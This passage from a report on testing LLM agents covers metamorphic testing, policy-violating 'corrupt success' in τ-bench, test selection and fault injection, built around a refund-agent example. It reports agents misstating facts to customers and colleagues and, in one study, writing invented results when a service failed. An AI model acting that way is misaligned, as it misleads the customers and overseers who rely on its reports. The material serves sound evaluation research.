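The rewordings have to preserve the meaning, which is hard to do. In one of the paper's examples, the original customer has three checked bags, while the reworded one has three bags along. An agent could reasonably treat these requests differently. In another example, the original question asks about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a reworded version asks about Paris, which removes some of the reasoning the agent would have to do. The first kind of mistake makes an agent look more fragile than it is, and the second makes it look more robust. Someone should read the rewordings before anyone draws conclusions from them.

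Metamorphic testing also misses errors that the agent makes every time. If the agent refunds the wrong card under both wordings, the end states match and the test passes. Adding changes that should alter the result in a known way helps. For example, moving the delivery date from 20 to 45 days ago should turn a refund into a refusal. ReliabilityBench, an agent benchmark, combines rewording with repeated runs and tool faults.

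### What a correct end state hides

Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent in τ-bench can break the required procedure and still reach the correct end state. Cao and colleagues call this "corrupt success" and measured how often it happens.

The researchers ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline tasks, four times per task. A judge, also GPT-5, then read each conversation along with the policy and the expected solution. It checked whether the agent followed the policy in its actions, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, and reported prices, dates and other data accurately. It also checked whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. A run counted as a success only if it reached the correct end state and passed all six checks.

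| Model | Domain | Success rate | After checks | pass^4 | After checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

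About 27% of GPT-5's successes and more than three quarters of Mistral-Large-3's broke at least one rule. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking originally but lower after the checks, so a team choosing between them by the original score alone could have picked the wrong one.

Some of the violations would have caused trouble. Kimi-K2-Thinking booked a customer on the correct flight but said it departed at 5 pm instead of 11 pm. GPT-5 looked up a customer who falsely claimed to be a Gold member and found that she had a regular membership, but still described her as Gold when it passed the case to a human colleague. The colleague could then have granted her compensation she wasn't entitled to. Both runs received full marks because the database was correct.

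The end state can also mislead in the other direction. In one airline conversation, GPT-5 rightly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered a new booking instead, which the policy allows. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 could not make the booking. The run passed because the task's author expected the database to stay unchanged, but it would have failed if GPT-5 had made the legitimate booking.

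The lower scores depend on the judge's accuracy. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and agreed with it in about 94% to 95% of cases for each model. Restoring GPT-5's two wrongly flagged runs would raise its airline score only from 0.44 to about 0.45. The retail results were checked less. People confirmed 89% of a random sample of 150 of the judge's findings, and if about one retail flag in ten is wrong, GPT-5's score there would be closer to 0.60 than 0.58. The effect of missed violations is less certain, because the airline review covered only flagged runs. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations and may have been lenient with them.

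The checks also count every violation as equally disqualifying, whether it's an unanswered question or a wrong charge, so a score of 0.58 doesn't mean that 42% of customers suffered harm. A shop could set a strict limit for mistakes involving money or identity and report milder ones separately.

### Fewer tasks, more runs

Repeated runs can be expensive. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running an agent once on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified at about $225, or 45 cents per task. At that price, 300 runs of one important task would cost $135, which most companies could afford, but 300 runs of the whole benchmark would cost $67,500.

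Asgari and colleagues studied test selection, which reduces testing by running only some of the tasks. They used published results from ten benchmarks, with 12 to 101 agents each, to compare fourteen ways of choosing tasks without first running the agent. They checked how well each subset predicted the agent's success rate on the full benchmark and how many failures it contained.

The best overall method for predicting the success rate was to group tasks by features such as topic and length, then take tasks from each group in turn. With a fifth of the tasks, its median error on SWE-bench Verified was 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for random selection. For GPT 5.2 Codex, it reduced the cost from $225 to $47, and its estimate was within 0.8 percentage points of the success rate on the full set of tasks.

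Finding failures requires a different selection of tasks. When a language model rated the difficulty of each task in advance, the agent failed a median of 53 of the 100 tasks rated hardest, compared with 27 of 100 random tasks. Rating all ten benchmarks cost about $45, and the ratings can be reused for every agent tested later. But because these 100 tasks are unusually hard, using them to estimate the agent's overall success rate would make it look much worse than it is, with a median error of about 26 points.

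Selection works less well on small benchmarks. A fifth of the τ-bench airline benchmark is only ten tasks, and the median error there ranged from 4 to 17 points depending on the method. Grouping was off by 13 points on those tasks and random selection by about 11, while on a set of competitive programming problems grouping was off by about 14 points and random selection by about 4. A team can't easily tell in advance which method will suit its tests, so random selection seems a sensible default for estimating a success rate.

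Asgari and colleagues counted each task as solved or unsolved, so their results don't show how well a subset predicts pass^k. This probably matters, because in their data for TerminalBench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, about a third of agent-task pairs had both successes and failures.

The team could use the savings for repeated runs. Running a random fifth of the tasks five times each costs about as much as running all of them once. The estimate of average success would usually be less accurate because it covers fewer tasks, but the team could also estimate pass^k for k up to five. It probably makes sense for the refund shop to use difficult tasks to look for new failures, and to save the hundreds of repeated runs for the few scenarios where a mistake would cost the most.

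## How fault injection is carried out on an agent

Repeated runs show how often the refund agent succeeds when its tools work. To learn what it does when the order lookup times out or the payment service doesn't reply, a tester must cause those faults deliberately. Much of the method comes from chaos engineering, which Netflix developed for its video service.

### Chaos engineering at Netflix

Netflix depends on many services running in rented data centres. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company began testing them with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines while customers are using Netflix. It runs only during working hours, so that engineers are available to respond. Because any machine could be shut down on any weekday, engineers learned to design every service to survive the loss of one. Netflix later added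 Chaos Kong exercises, which simulate the failure of an entire Amazon data-centre region.

A chaos experiment starts with the steady state, a measurable output that shows the system is working normally. Netflix uses the number of videos that customers start each second, which follows a predictable daily pattern. Its engineers then predict how a fault will affect that number, inject the fault for one group of users, and compare that group with a control group.

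Basiri and colleagues illustrate this with the bookmark service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. Engineers split a small percentage of users into two groups and make every bookmark request fail for one group. If bookmarks are non-essential, videos will start from the beginning for that group, and both groups will start videos at about the same rate. If the rates differ, the engineers have found a weakness to fix.

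Including only a few users in an experiment limits the damage. Engineers may also stop early if internal measurements such as response times look bad, even when the number of video starts hasn't fallen. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, an online statement of the method last updated in March 2019, lists limiting the "blast radius" as a separate principle. Netflix also repeats its experiments automatically, because engineers change the system hundreds of times a day and old results become less reliable. In 2017, Chaos Monkey ran continuously on weekdays and Chaos Kong ran once a month.

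### How it differs from other stress tests

A load test sends a system more requests than usual to find the point at which it slows down or fails. Chaos engineers can also inject a traffic surge as a fault, but they state beforehand what should stay the same and compare the result with a control.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) inject only ordinary faults, such as outages and malformed output. They exclude adversarial attacks, in which someone picks the inputs most likely to cause harm and tries others when those fail. An agent that handles ordinary faults well could still obey instructions hidden in a product review.

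Fault injection can also take place in a sandbox. In *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling*, Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2018) consider this the main difference from chaos engineering, which they define as fault injection in production. Production has real traffic and the system's full complexity, but injecting faults there risks corrupting data and causing financial losses.

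Several agent projects that use the word "chaos" don't meet that standard. Gupta (2026) claims that *ReliabilityBench* is the first systematic application of chaos engineering principles to agent evaluation, but its agents work in four simulated domains. AgentChaos, a toolkit for injecting faults into agents, is advertised as a way to evaluate robustness "before deployment". Iannillo and colleagues intend MCP-Injector for staging environments, which are test copies of a live system. The standard is strict, though, and even Zhang and colleagues tested their own system on three Java applications in what they call a "production-ready environment", not on a company's live service.

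A sandbox seems the right place to start testing an agent that can pay out money, but it may leave out interactions that nobody thought to copy. Basiri and colleagues describe a service that returned a temporary error, which a cache then stored and served to other clients. The refund agent could similarly save "order not found" to its memory during a brief outage and turn the customer away the next day. A test that clears the memory after every run would miss this failure.

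### Correctness and acceptable behaviour

Zhang and colleagues write that chaos engineering investigates resilience, not functional correctness. This works for Netflix because a video that starts is usually the right one. But the refund agent can answer every customer while applying last year's policy. The number of completed conversations would look normal, and if the fault caused duplicate payments, the number of refunds would even rise.

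The agent's steady state therefore has to include correctness. For the shop, it could be the share of conversations where the payment records are right and the agent's closing message agrees with them. This is harder to monitor than video starts, because someone has to know the right answer. In a sandbox, the tester chooses the order and the policy, so they can work out the answer beforehand. In production, the shop might learn of a wrong refund only when a customer complains, which may be too late to stop the experiment.

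The tester also has to decide what the agent should do under each fault. It may recover, for instance by repeating a lookup that timed out. It may use a fallback, as Netflix does when it starts a film from the beginning. Or it may stop and report truthfully that it could not finish. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) lists eight possible actions, including retrying, substituting another tool, escalating to a person and terminating. It also limits the number of attempts, time and cost so that recovery can't continue forever.

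If the payment service is permanently down, no agent can issue the refund. A test that counts only completed refunds would give the same score to an agent that says "I couldn't issue the refund, and a colleague will contact you" and one that falsely says the refund went through. The honest agent should pass, although the shop may want to count such runs separately because each one creates work for its staff.

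Fallbacks also need limits. In one run that Iannillo and colleagues describe, an agent converted units from memory instead of using its tools, and the judge still gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Relying on memory is probably fine for converting miles to kilometres, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a customer qualifies for a refund, since the shop can change its policy at any time.

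### Where testers inject faults

The most common place to inject faults is between the agent and its tools. MCP-Injector does this for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. It is a proxy, a program that relays messages between the agent and the tools, and neither needs any changes. It reads each call, selects a fault or none, injects any fault by altering, delaying or withholding the result, and records what it did. *AgentCheck* (2026) also alters tool responses and sorts its faults into execution, data-quality and security problems.

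Testers can also interfere with the connection to the model, as AgentChaos does in the web traffic between the scaffold and the model provider. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can delay the model's reply or raise a rate-limit error, and that marks the affected step in the record of the run. These faults mainly test the scaffold, since a model that never receives the request can't respond to the problem. If the provider refuses a request just after the refund goes through, the scaffold has to save the conversation and make sure the customer eventually hears about the refund.

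In systems with several agents, testers can also inject faults into the messages between agents. For example, a tester can drop a fraud-checking agent's reply to the refund agent's request for approval, then see whether the refund agent waits, asks again or treats the silence as approval. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) focuses on these communication faults. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) also covers guardrails, which are checks that block prohibited actions.

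Memory faults resemble the stale-context fault that Suresh Babu and Agrawal inject, where the agent works from outdated information. A more direct test would be to add a false 60-day return window to the refund agent's memory, then check whether the agent still reads the current 30-day policy. The false entry could mislead the agent in every later conversation until someone corrects it.

### Types of fault

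Each fault below could affect the refund agent, though how it ought to respond depends on what other information it can obtain.

| Fault | What happens | Acceptable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The order lookup doesn't reply within 30 seconds | Retry a limited number of times, then hand over the case |
| Rate limit | The lookup refuses the call because of too many requests | Wait before retrying, and tell the customer about a long delay |
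| Explicit error | The lookup replies that the order service is unavailable | Use another source or hand over the case |
| Truncated result | The record shows two of the three items in the order | Fetch the full record before deciding |
| Changed schema | The refund tool now calls the "amount" field "value" | Read the tool's new description and correct the call |
| Stale data | The policy tool returns last year's 60-day rule | Check the policy's date and fetch the current version |
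| Well-formed false value | The record gives a delivery date 20 days ago instead of 45 | Compare it with the courier's record, if there is one |

False values are the hardest faults to test fairly. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) creates them by changing a number by 20% to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field, while leaving the underlying data intact. An agent can detect some of these changes, such as a price of $50 for a purchase that the customer has said cost $35. But it can't know that a delivery date is wrong if it has only one source for the date. A failure in that case shows that the shop needs a second source and is weak evidence about the agent.

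An agent could also seem good at noticing faults because it reports problems whether or not they exist. Kraishan therefore measures how often agents report a problem in runs with no injected fault. Before collecting data, Kraishan also tests the injector with a script that confirms, among other things, that the control condition never produces a fault and that each fault fires exactly once.

### How long a fault lasts

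Iannillo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of persistence. A permanent fault affects every call until someone fixes the cause, a transient fault soon clears on its own, and an intermittent fault recurs in bursts. Retrying works well for a transient fault but wastes time on a permanent one. With an intermittent fault, the agent may wrongly treat the problem as resolved after one successful lookup.

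The same error message can also have different causes that call for different responses. Gupta distinguishes a temporary rate limit, where a retry can succeed, from a suspended account, where it can't.

To make their faults realistic, Iannillo and colleagues based them on reported failures. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools and had GPT-4o classify them. Two researchers independently labelled a sample of 117 threads and mostly agreed. About 91% of the faults in the resulting mix are permanent, and 71% are explicit errors. The real share of brief faults is probably higher, because few people would report a two-second outage. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and treat the mix as a stress profile. A team with records of its own outages should probably use those instead.

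A tester can repeat a schedule of random faults by reusing its seed, the number that determines the random choices. But the agent may call its tools in a different order, so a fault scheduled for the third call may break the policy lookup in one run and the refund in the next. Tying the fault to the first call to the refund tool avoids this.

To compare two agents under the same faults, the tester also has to generate both schedules from the same seed. Suresh Babu and Agrawal describe their schedules as matched, but they list the method being tested among the inputs to the seed. If their code follows that description, different methods could face different faults.

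The settings may also behave differently than intended. Iannillo and colleagues configured an intermittent delay to affect about a quarter of calls during an episode, but in the finished program it affects only about 10%. They report the discrepancy, and only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired in their experiment were transient or intermittent.

### Runs that never meet a fault

Suppose a tester gives every tool call a 10% chance of failing and the refund agent makes five calls per conversation. If the faults are independent, the share of runs without any fault is

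(1 − 0.1)^5 = 0.59.

So 59% of the "fault" runs contain no fault. An agent that always succeeds without faults and fails half the time when it meets one would still succeed in about 80% of all runs, which makes it look more robust than it is. The share of fault-free runs falls as tasks get longer, and with 20 calls it would be only 12%.

The tester therefore needs to log every fault that fires, the call it affected and what the agent received. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, 12.2% of the runs in the fault condition had no faults, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. The three kinds of agent they tested encountered an average of 8.6, 2.3 and 1.8 faults per run. An agent that makes more calls, or retries more often, gives the injector more chances to insert a fault.

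Kraishan avoids much of this variation by injecting one fault at a set point in each run, but faults aimed at a particular tool fired in fewer than three quarters of the runs because the agent didn't always call that tool at or after the chosen point. Kraishan excludes the runs where the fault didn't fire. This shows more clearly how agents respond to faults, but the remaining runs may differ from the full set, so a tester should report results both with and without the excluded runs.

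The log should also show when automatic retries hid a fault from the model, as may have happened in Rabanser and colleagues' tests. Such a run tests the scaffold's retry code rather than the model's judgement.

### A refund that times out

The refund agent faces a harder problem when the payment service issues a refund but the confirmation is lost. The preprint *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) studies this situation with support tickets and similar records. The agent may perform the action twice if it retries, or hide a failure if it assumes success.

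The shop can test this in a sandbox with a test payment service. A run with the fault would go as follows:

1. A customer asks for a refund on $35 headphones. The agent looks up the order, reads the policy and gets the customer's agreement.
2. The agent calls the refund tool. The proxy forwards the call, and the payment service records the refund.
3. The proxy withholds the confirmation and gives the agent a timeout error after 30 seconds.
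4. The agent decides what to do. All later calls work normally.
5. When the conversation ends, a script counts the refunds in the payment service's own records, and a person or a judge compares the count with what the agent told the customer.

The tester also needs runs in which the proxy drops the refund call before it reaches the payment service. The agent gets the same error, but no refund has been made. Without these runs, an agent that never retries would look safe.

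| Agent's response to the timeout | If the refund went through | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a new refund request | Customer receives $70 | Customer receives $35 |
| Announces that the refund succeeded | True, by luck | False, and the customer gets nothing |
| Announces that the refund failed | False, and the customer may ask again | True, but the customer still needs a refund |
| Checks the payment records, then acts | Customer receives $35 | Customer receives $35 |
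| Says the outcome is unknown and hands over the case | A colleague confirms the refund | A colleague issues the refund |

Some existing fault injectors can't simulate a tool call that runs but whose response is lost. In Gupta's pseudocode, an injected timeout returns an error without running the tool, and MCP-Injector's "silent drop" never contacts the server. Retrying is always safe under these faults, so an agent that retries every payment would look robust.

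The shop can also make retries safe in its software by using an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the scaffold repeats a request, so the payment service can detect the repeat and not pay again. This prevents duplicates but may still leave it unclear to the agent whether the refund exists, so the shop also needs reconciliation, which means checking the payment service's records after a failure. When Xu switched off reconciliation and kept the duplicate protection, no duplicates occurred, but the outcome stayed unknown in every confirmed run where the program crashed after the action. Xu replayed recorded model replies, so the results concern the surrounding software. The refund experiment has to run the model live because it partly tests the model's decisions.

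The control runs use the same request, starting data and model version as the runs with injected faults, but the proxy forwards everything unchanged. The tester needs many control runs because outcomes can vary even without faults. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of a task ended in the same state only 63% of the time.

**Hypothesis.** The shop might predict that under either fault, the share of runs with exactly one refund and a truthful closing message will be within five percentage points of the control. With 300 runs per condition and a success rate near 95%, chance alone would often produce a difference of two points but rarely one above 3.5. The shop should also predict that no run will produce two refunds. Runs in which the agent admits uncertainty and hands the case to a colleague would be acceptable but recorded separately, and the shop would count them as successes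 only if the test includes the colleague's follow-up.

The refund count has to come from the payment service, because the scaffold's log shows only a timeout. The script should wait for pending payments to finish before counting. It should also confirm that the fault fired at the right moment. Xu could not verify this for 500 of the original trials on each of two computer platforms, and ran a new set with better logging.

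It also matters which customer order the test uses. If the refund tool blocks refunds beyond the order's total, a second $35 refund on a $35 order will fail and the agent's mistake will do no harm. If the customer bought two pairs and returned one, the second refund will go through and cost the shop $35. Testing both orders shows whether the agent avoided the mistake or the tool blocked it.

**Stopping rule.** Each run ends after 15 tool calls or ten minutes. The whole experiment stops immediately if a payment appears outside the test account. A single duplicate refund disproves the prediction that there will be none, so the shop can either stop and fix the problem or finish the planned 300 runs to estimate how often duplicates occur. The shop should choose before starting, because stopping whenever the results look good would make the agent seem more reliable than it is.

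If the agent passes, the shop could try a milder version in production, such as failing the order lookup in a few conversations while a colleague stands by. To test the lost confirmation, the shop could use its own employees' orders, so that a duplicate refund is easy to reverse.

### Proposals for regular testing

*Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) outlines a doctoral project that plans to review existing tools, build a framework for experiments on multi-agent systems and try it with the professional services firm Deloitte. The experiments would isolate failures in sandboxes, and the project is due to finish by December 2028. The proposal reports a literature review but no experiments on agents, so it gives reasons to try chaos engineering but no evidence that it works. Owotogbe later co-wrote the MCP-Injector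 study, which does test agents.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends in *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* that developers inject faults at least monthly in non-production environments and block any release that fails. For each scenario, they should write down which fallback should activate, how much loss of capability is acceptable and how long recovery may take. AWS also recommends quarterly "game days", on which staff practise responding to deliberate failures.

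This is sensible advice, but AWS cites no data showing that teams who follow it have fewer incidents, or that monthly testing works better than quarterly. AWS's criteria also don't explicitly include a correct result or a truthful message, so an agent could meet them by activating the right fallback on time and still refund the customer twice. A fixed schedule may not be the best trigger for testing, because a shop that changes its prompt every week would need to repeat the refund experiment after each change.

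## What fault-injection experiments have found

Published results from fault-injection experiments seem to conflict on how well agents handle faults. In one experiment, agents finished more than 90% of tasks under every type of fault, while in another their average score fell by 60%. Much of the difference probably comes from whether the agent could work around the fault. The refund agent can repeat an order lookup that timed out, but if all the shop's tools stay broken, the best it can do is tell the customer about the problem.

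### Permanent and temporary faults

Iannillo and colleagues tested MCP-Injector on 25 tasks, on subjects ranging from unit conversion to weather data. They used two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters. Each model ran in three scaffolds: a planning loop from the benchmark MCP-Bench, OpenAI's Agents SDK, and LangChain. A third of the runs had no proxy, a third had a proxy that forwarded everything unchanged, and a third had a proxy that injected faults. With three repetitions, this made

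25 tasks × 2 models × 3 scaffolds × 3 conditions × 3 repetitions = 1,350 runs.

Scores with the passive proxy were close to those without a proxy, so the relaying itself did little or no harm.

The injected faults follow the mix of failures the researchers compiled from public discussions of MCP tools. The shares below come from the 13,824 threads in which GPT-4o could identify both the type and the persistence of a failure.

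| Reported failure | Share | What it would look like to the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 71.2% | The order lookup replies "access denied" |
| Wrong but well-formed output | 13.7% | The record shows a different delivery date |
| No reply | 8.2% | The refund tool never answers |
| Output in the wrong format | 4.0% | The amount arrives as text instead of a number |
| Slow reply | 1.5% | The policy arrives after 30 seconds |
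| Small error in the output | 1.4% | One character of the order number is wrong |

MCP-Injector's simulated failures can be cruder than real ones. To simulate wrong output, it replaces about a third of the words in the reply with random values. A model could probably detect that more easily than a single wrong date.

The judge's average score for task completion fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. Agents seldom crashed or ran out of time. Depending on the model and scaffold, 88% to 97% of runs ended with an answer when the injector was on, compared with 95% to 100% with the passive proxy. Among tasks that the agent finished under both conditions, the score still fell by 57%, so most of the loss came from poor answers rather than missing ones.

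This is a severe test because MCP-Injector picks a fault at the agent's first tool call and, if the fault is permanent, applies it to every later call to every tool. Permanent explicit errors make up about 66% of the fault mix, so in well over half of the fault runs the agent's tools returned only error messages, and neither retrying nor switching tools could help. The score of 3.23 therefore mostly measures how well an agent can answer without tools. Unit conversion lost only 19% of its score, presumably because a model can do the arithmetic itself, while a task on gaming trends lost 97%. In a real shop, the order lookup would often keep working while the refund tool was down, so the agent would have more information to use.

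The score also depends on which behaviour the judge rewards. GPT-4o mini scored each finished run five times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the researchers used the median, which reduces random noise but not consistent mistakes. One agent reported that it couldn't use the map search and offered to try a different approach, and it scored 0 on every criterion. Another agent's tool calls failed, so it answered a question about upcoming AI conferences from memory, and it scored 9.4 for the task and 9.8 for its use of tools. A business would probably prefer the first agent. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that correctly reports an outage is scored much like one that fails to use its tools, so part of the fall from 8.08 to 3.23 may come from low scores for good behaviour.

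Gupta used milder faults in the January 2026 benchmark ReliabilityBench. About 70% of the faults were of types that a retry could fix, such as a brief timeout. The agents attempted 20 tasks in areas such as customer support and online shopping, twice each in every setting. The 1,280 runs used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are both old now.

In a separate test of fault types, agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial responses, 77 with a mixture and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm and suggests that agents struggle to wait before retrying. But rate limits caused only two to four more failures in 80 runs than the other conditions, which could easily be chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell further, from about 97% to 84%, when faults were combined with reworded instructions.

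Rabanser and colleagues' Princeton study also found little loss of accuracy under tool faults, perhaps because automatic retries hid most of them from the agents. These findings are compatible with the MCP-Injector result, because agents can do well when retrying works and badly when it can't. An average over both kinds of fault mainly reflects how many of each the tester chose.

Faults between the scaffold and the model can also make many runs fail. AgentChaos, presented at the software engineering conference ASE 2026, alters the replies that the scaffold receives from the model provider. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, report that it lowered pass@1 by up to 50 points. This is the largest drop, so a typical fault may do much less damage. The 50-point figure also can't be compared directly with the 60% fall in MCP-Injector, which is a relative change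 in a judge's score rather than a change in the share of successful runs.

### Model size, scaffold and layout

Iannillo and colleagues conclude that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance" for the two models they tested. They divided each agent's score under faults by its score without them and compared these ratios between the models. The larger model's ratio was lower by an estimated 0.009, with a 95% interval from 0.39 lower to 0.37 higher. Agents kept about 40% of their score overall, so this interval is wide enough to include a large advantage for either model. The experiment found no sign that size helps, but it was too imprecise to rule that out.

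The comparison would be hard to generalise even with a narrower interval. Both models belong to one family, and without faults they scored almost the same on the runs they finished (8.37 and 8.13). The tasks were easy enough that the larger model had little chance to show extra ability. It left more runs with faults unfinished, 20 compared with 10, but nearly all of these hit the 50-minute time limit. Both models ran on one desktop computer, where a larger model would usually be slower, so the difference may partly reflect the hardware. When the larger model finished, its answers scored slightly higher than the smaller one's.

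The scaffolds differed somewhat more. Agents in LangChain lost an average of 4.26 points under faults. Compared with LangChain, agents lost 0.93 points more in the planning loop (interval 0.01 to 1.86) and 0.84 points more in OpenAI's Agents SDK (interval includes zero). The planning loop also made more tool calls and therefore met more faults, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to error handling. The researchers call the evidence suggestive, which seems about right.

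Gupta also compared scaffolds and claims that simpler agents recover better. The simple design, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The more complex one, Reflexion, adds a step in which the model reviews its failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%), a gap of about 14 points. A rough 95% interval for the gap is

0.135 ± 1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 47 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 52) = 0.135 ± 0.170,

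or from −3 to 31 points. The calculation treats every fault as independent, but many of them occurred in the same 20 tasks, so the true interval is probably wider. Reflexion's extra step could plausibly get in the way of a simple retry, but these numbers are also compatible with no difference at all.

The evidence about structure is much stronger for systems with several agents. *When Messages Go Wrong* compared a sequential layout, in which each agent passes its work to the next, with a hierarchical layout and a flat one. It covered 100 tasks in five domains with three model configurations, for more than 29,000 runs in total. The experiments lost, delayed or damaged messages between the agents, and 15,882 of the scheduled faults reached their target. The flat layout still succeeded in 53.0% of runs with faults, compared with 3.3% for the sequential layout and 3.2% for the hierarchical one.

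The gap is so large because of messages that hand evidence to the agent making the final check or decision. When one of these failed to arrive, the flat layout's success rate was about 67 points higher than the other two layouts', but when an earlier message failed, the layouts differed by less than one point. In the flat layout, the final agent often had another way to get the same evidence. Suppose a fraud-checking agent's findings never reach the refund agent. If the refund agent can read the fraud record itself, it needs one extra lookup. If it can't, the whole case may fail. A sequential system with a backup way to get evidence might therefore do nearly as well as a flat one.

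The same researchers compared changing the layout with changing the model on 1,408 cases with matching faults. Switching to the flat layout turned 19% to 27% of the failures into successes, while switching models did so for only 0.2% to 4.5%. This fits the idea that a model can't compensate for information it never receives. It is weaker evidence about faults where the information is available but the model has to find it.

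### What agents do after an error

In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the larger model usually attributed the failure to a mistake in its own tool call, then tried a slightly different call or a similar tool. It did not determine in any of these runs whether the fault was temporary or permanent. One agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

The scaffold also affects how agents respond to tool failures. In the planning loop, agents called a different tool after 68% of failures and answered without trying more tools after only 11%. In the other two scaffolds, they stopped using tools after almost half of the failures. Switching tools helps if only one is down, but wastes time and money if all of them are.

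An agent's response to an error can also depend on how the scaffold presents it. Woo and colleagues studied this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Scaffolds normally leave the error in the tool's reply. With the error there, five of six models retried the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, although retrying was the correct response. When the researchers removed the failed call from the conversation and restated the error in the user's message, the same five models made the right choice almost every time.

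As a side effect, the new form made Llama models more likely to keep calling tools after errors that no retry could fix. In the normal form, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of these errors. In the new form, which removes the failed call and adds a one-sentence note of advice, it stopped after only 2%. A smaller Llama model kept calling tools in all 60 cases, even when the note said "Do not call any tool again." Llama-3.3-70B stopped every time when the failed call stayed in the conversation and the note followed it as a new user message.

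Woo and colleagues built this last form into the software that runs the model and tested it on two benchmarks of tool failures. On ToolMaze, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Qwen3-8B's success with temporary faults rose from 3% to 43%. On Loud/Quiet, which scores the final state of a longer conversation, they found no measurable change, possibly because better advice at a single step isn't enough to complete a long task.

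They also gave a coding agent tasks in which a data service refused access. Without the note, the agent reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in the other 5. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12 and invented nothing. The sample is small, but a shop would want this behavior from an agent that can't reach its payment service.

The gains depend on correct advice. The software recognised errors by their wording and gave correct advice for only about 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A version given the exact injected fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher, which suggests that tools should label errors as temporary or permanent where they can. The experiments also provide little evidence of whether models can diagnose a fault unaided, because the models get instructions in the note. When a ToolMaze fault is permanent, a pass means only that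 the agent stopped.

Advice to retry can do harm if the tool moves money. Woo and colleagues recommend limiting it to calls that are safe to repeat. Xu measured what happens without such protection by replaying 96 recorded model replies through several versions of the software that carries out tool actions. After crashes and repeated requests, the three simple versions performed the action more than once in 117 of 200 trials, while the full version never did. In a later test with lost or late confirmations, the simple versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials and the full version in 0 of 100.

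All 34 trials without a duplicate in that later test involved one type of action, a case change that the target system allows only from a particular starting state. The first attempt changed the state, so the system rejected the second. A refund tool that blocks refunds beyond the order's total gives similar but partial protection.

The full version handled about 3 actions per second on a Windows computer, compared with about 21 for the simplest version. On Linux, it handled 42, compared with 319. Three per second is still more than most shops need for refunds. Unresolved actions were a harder trade-off than speed. When the full version couldn't save its own evidence of an action, it left 75 of 100 such actions unresolved rather than mark them complete, so someone would have had to check them.

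Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, all from the same 24 constructed cases. The matching results show that the software behaves consistently on both systems, but they aren't independent evidence that it would prevent duplicates in other tasks.

### Silent faults and the evidence an agent has seen

When a tool returns an error, the agent has a sign that something went wrong, but some failures give no immediate sign. *When Messages Go Wrong* checked 8,335 failed runs and found no such sign in 20.7% of them. When the fault removed part of a message, the share was 76.2%, because the remaining text still looked like a complete message.

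The MCP-Injector runs hint at the same problem, but less strongly. Agents made an average of 7.5 faulty tool calls per run when the fault corrupted the content of replies, compared with 4.2 when every call returned an error. They may have continued because they didn't notice the corruption, but a partly readable reply also gives an agent more reason to continue than an error does.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that acts on a false tool result has ignored evidence only if it had already seen evidence contradicting that result. Suppose the refund tool reports success but records no refund. One agent tells the customer that the money is on its way and checks the payment records only afterwards. Another checks the records first, sees no refund, and still tells the customer that the money is on its way. Both agents make the same false statement, but only the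 second ignored evidence it had seen.

The researchers express this as a condition on timing. If T_E is the step at which contrary evidence becomes visible and T_S is the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact, the agent neglected the evidence only if it relied on the false result and

T_E < T_S.

The researchers tested five models on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, using 30 cases for each of four faults. They included a case only after confirming that an agent could have found the contrary evidence in time through the normal tools. The study covers 1,191 runs with faults, but its main results use only the first run of each case for each model. The last column of the table leaves out some control cases for the third fault.

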